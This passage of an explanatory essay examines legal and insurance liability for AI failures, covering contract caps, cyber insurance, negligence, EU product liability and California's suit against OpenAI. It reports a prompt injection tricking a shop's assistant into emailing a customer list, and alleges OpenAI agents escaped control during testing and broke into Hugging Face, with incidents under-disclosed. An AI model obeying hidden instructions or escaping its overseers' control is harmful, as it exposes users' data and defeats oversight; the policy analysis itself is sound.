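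| Outsiders' claims the developer takes over | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer takes over | Claims about the customer's inputs and data, or about prohibited use | Claims about the customer's applications and content, or about use that breaks the contract |

OpenAI replaced its version in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The newer contract seems to keep the cap. According to *OpenAI Business Terms*, ConductAtlas' machine-written summary of the contract, customers can still recover no more than they paid in the past year.

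Both caps apply to the customer as well as the developer, but both contracts exempt the *indemnities* in the last row, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues. If the shop's customers sued OpenAI over the assistant, the software firm might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages without limit, because the assistant is the firm's application. But if the firm lost money because the model was easy to trick, it could normally recover no more than a year's fees. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, and a customer need not pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

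Anthropic's liability cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. Its terms also treat neither side as the drafter. Courts often interpret an unclear clause against whoever wrote it, so this provision removes an advantage the small firm would otherwise have.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are more explicit about agents. Customers choose an agent's access and instructions, must supervise it in proportion to what could go wrong, and "are responsible for actions they take". These terms write into a contract the view that deploying businesses should carry most of the responsibility. Customers can accept them or go without the service, though a bank may be able to negotiate better terms.

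### What the insurer pays

The shop's best hope is a cyber insurance policy, which typically covers investigation, letters to customers, legal defence and some claims by the people affected. Ordinary business liability insurance usually excludes data leaks.

Even a cyber policy may not clearly cover the loss. Many policies cover "unauthorised access", but nobody broke into the shop's system. The assistant had permission to read the list and to send email, and it did both. In 2024 the insurer Coalition addressed this by adding AI-related security failures to what its policies cover. A shop whose policy lacks such wording might have to argue that tricking the assistant counts as unauthorised access. That argument seems reasonable, but making it takes time and legal help.

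Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It removes cover for claims connected with almost any use of AI, which would make the software firm's professional policy close to worthless.

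Insurers worry that many customers could suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $13 million. If all the shops use one model that fails for all of them at once, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the $1 billion year could bankrupt the insurer.

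In 2025 the start-up Armilla also began offering specialist insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. This suits a chatbot whose answers deteriorate, but it may not help with prompt injection, because a model that was always easy to trick has not become worse.

An insurer can also refuse to pay because of what the customer wrote when applying. Insurers now ask AI companies for records of testing and human oversight. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich warns that an insurer may treat a company's answers as guarantees and deny a claim if they prove untrue. A shop that says a person approves every outgoing email, for example, could lose its cover if nobody does. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had wrongly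 said it used multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

Halbreich also describes an insurance gap that could affect the software firm. Policies for professional mistakes usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the mistake happened. If a larger company buys the firm, the old policy typically covers conduct before the sale and a new one covers conduct after it. A claim about an assistant that the firm built before the sale and maintained badly afterwards may fall outside both.

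If the shop's insurer pays the $70,000 minus a $10,000 deductible, the software firm pays up to its cap, and no customer sues, the $290,000 loss ends up as follows:

| Who bears it | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers | $200,000 |
| Insurer | $60,000 |
| Shop | $24,000 |
| Software firm | $6,000 |
| Model developer | $0 |

The shop and its insurer still have some reason to prevent the next leak, and the insurer may raise the premium. The developer's only financial reason to prevent it is that the shop or the firm might choose another model.

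### Proving that a developer was negligent

The customers never agreed to the developer's terms, so the liability cap does not bind them. They could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that US law has not settled whether AI companies have a duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. A claim can also fail because courts often refuse damages for purely financial harm. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income lost through the gas company's alleged negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. A claim for the shop's $20,000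 in lost sales might fail for a similar reason.

A developer would be less able to argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that courts ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. Every published prompt injection makes the next leak more foreseeable. The paper applies this mainly to organisations that deploy agents, so it weakens the shop's defence too.

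Causation is probably the hardest part. Suppose better training would have halved the rate at which the model obeys hidden instructions. Then, for any one message that worked, there is a 50% chance that the better-trained model would have resisted it. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so every claimant in this position loses, even though poor training caused half of the leaks. If better training would have cut the rate by 60%, they could all win, and the developer would pay for some leaks that would have happened anyway.

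The claim is even weaker when the attacker is persistent. In the earlier example of the staff assistant, one message in 2,000 got past both the model and the filter, and the attacker sent 10,000, so the chance of at least one success was about 99%. Halving the model's error rate lowers that chance only to 92%, so better training would have prevented about one leak in 13.

Causation is easier to prove against the shop than against the developer. If the shop had blocked its assistant from emailing outside addresses, the assistant could not have sent the list to a stranger, however many messages arrived. When a safeguard works every time, it is easy to show that omitting it caused the harm. This is harder to show for training, which only makes harm less likely. Negligence law may therefore push liability towards deployers, even where the developer could have prevented more harm for the same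 money.

Claimants could improve their chances by rerunning the attack many times on the old model and on a better-trained version of it. But usually only the developer has the old model, and the better-trained version may not exist.

Plaintiffs who sue developers tend to combine several legal theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for an individual, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. The negligence claims can survive if a court decides that a chatbot is not a product. Florida's June 2026 suit also combines negligence with strict liability, and adds public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suppliers of AI tools cannot always leave liability to their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*,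 a 2024 case about software that screens job applicants, a federal court let a discrimination claim proceed on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent.

### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims against developers much easier. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Older products stay under rules from 1985.

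The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. As *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, the court also considers a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control, and it does not owe less because a hacker exploited the weakness.

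Two provisions make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. Developers' commercial terms limit their liability, but no contract can limit this kind.

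None of this would help the shop or its customers. Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, so a business cannot recover its losses. It also leaves data leaks to data protection law.

| What happens | Can anyone claim under the directive? |
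|---|---|
| A hacked heating controller sets fire to a family's home | Yes |
| A defective AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| The same agent deletes a company's accounts | No |
| The shop's assistant leaks 20,000 home addresses | No |
| An escaped agent breaks into another company's servers | No |

These rules will give developers and manufacturers more reason to prevent harm inside the home than to prevent the harms that have made AI security a political issue. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to prove negligence against AI companies and could have covered some of the cases in the "No" rows, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

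### California's suit against OpenAI

California has chosen claims that avoid much of the trouble with causation. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares.

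California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed safeguards and moved ahead despite evidence that its defences were too weak. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

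At least one allegation in the complaint fits poorly with OpenAI's published timeline. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but OpenAI has said that an alert on its own network led its investigators to the connection.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other laboratories have disclosed escapes and intrusions. This may show that the suit is selective, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

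California is asking the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return improperly obtained money and surrender profits from the alleged violations. It also wants each defendant to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each misleading statement to each customer counted, the total could reach billions of dollars. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

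To win penalties for deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but it doesn't have to trace anyone's loss to a particular training decision. Victims may get little, though. Hugging Face's losses didn't come from paying OpenAI, so an order to return improperly obtained money probably wouldn't cover them. To recover them, Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim.

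The nuisance claim could matter more than the penalties, because it would let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The complaint argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Courts have disagreed about whether nuisance law extends this far. California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

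Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but no ruling had been reported by early December. Campaign groups including Public Citizen filed a similar case in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, so it avoids OpenAI's objection to being singled out. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same competition statute and asks for court orders instead of money.

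### What liability has done in other industries

AI liability is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, so the evidence comes from other products. It gives some support both to people who want developers to pay for damage and to people who fear the consequences of making them pay.

A 1993 study by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers with different product liability costs. At the average level of liability, these costs were associated with 15% more spending on research and development relative to sales. At very high levels, they were associated with less. Companies seem to have responded to moderate liability by redesigning their products, and to extreme liability by giving up on some of them. The study is old, and companies that face more liability may differ in other ways, but it is evidence against the claim that any liability at all stops innovation.

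A study of medical implants, which have a supply chain resembling that of AI, is less reassuring. Around 1990 a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap plastic for them. Large suppliers then became reluctant to sell materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others, while patenting by the plastics suppliers hardly changed. Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection in 1998.

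A model developer is in some ways like DuPont, which supplied plastic to an implant maker. It sells a general-purpose ingredient and cannot inspect every use. If it had to pay for every failure in a hospital, it might stop selling to hospitals. But DuPont could easily abandon implants because they brought in very little revenue, whereas AI developers depend on business customers. They would be more likely to raise prices or impose conditions in large markets, and to withdraw from small, risky ones. DuPont's plastic was also an ordinary material that the implant maker had used badly, whereas some of a model's dangerous behaviour comes from its training.

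**Care by the customer.** A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once the aircraft reached 18 years of age. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that after the exemption began, when owners and pilots could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, they took more precautions and accidents became less likely. Shavell's model of drivers and pedestrians predicts this result, which is a reason not to make developers pay for everything, since their customers might then take less care. The comparison is limited because careless pilots risk their own lives, while a careless shop mostly risks other people's data.

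American states began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches at different times. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used those differences, together with identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009, to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6.1% on average. Part of this modest benefit may have come from warned customers protecting themselves rather than from better security. A similar duty for AI incidents might do more good where victims currently hear nothing.

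Rules can also encourage safeguards that are less effective than they appear. Many notification laws exempt encrypted data, which gives companies a reason to encrypt. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses among hospitals that adopted encryption, and more losses through insider fraud and missing equipment. An AI law that excused any company with a prompt injection filter could have the same weakness.

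In theory, insurers make their customers safer by charging careless ones more. In a 2019 study, Romanosky and three colleagues examined more than 235 cyber insurance filings with American state regulators and found that the price usually depended most on the customer's revenue or assets, and less on particular security controls. Insurers became stricter after heavy ransomware losses around 2020, and many began to demand multi-factor authentication. It is hard to tell how much this reduced attacks, since companies were improving their security for other reasons too. Insurers of AI have even less evidence for setting prices, because there are few past losses and the products change every few months.

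### Damage larger than a company can pay

Most of this evidence comes from harms that a large company could afford to pay for. Liability deters much less when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would therefore turn down a $200 million safeguard that eliminated the risk.

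Large firms may also limit their liability by moving dangerous work into separate companies with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied industries in which workers were exposed to long-term hazards. They estimated that such efforts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A frontier developer cannot easily do this with training, which costs billions of dollars, but it could let small companies deploy its riskiest agents under contracts like those above.

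Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive to prevent damage. Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or other financial guarantee for cleaning up their wells, and Judson Boomhower compared producers before and after the requirement took effect. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially. Some left the business, and most of their wells passed to larger companies with better records. Insurers can set a sensible price for this cover because the cost of sealing a well is fairly predictable, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI system that might disable a power grid.

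The American nuclear industry uses a pool instead. Each operator buys private insurance for its own reactors, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, every operator has to contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier AI would pay victims more than one bankrupt developer could, and would give each developer a financial reason to care how its rivals test their systems. It would still be too small for the worst disasters, and the nuclear industry has federal inspectors in addition to its pool.
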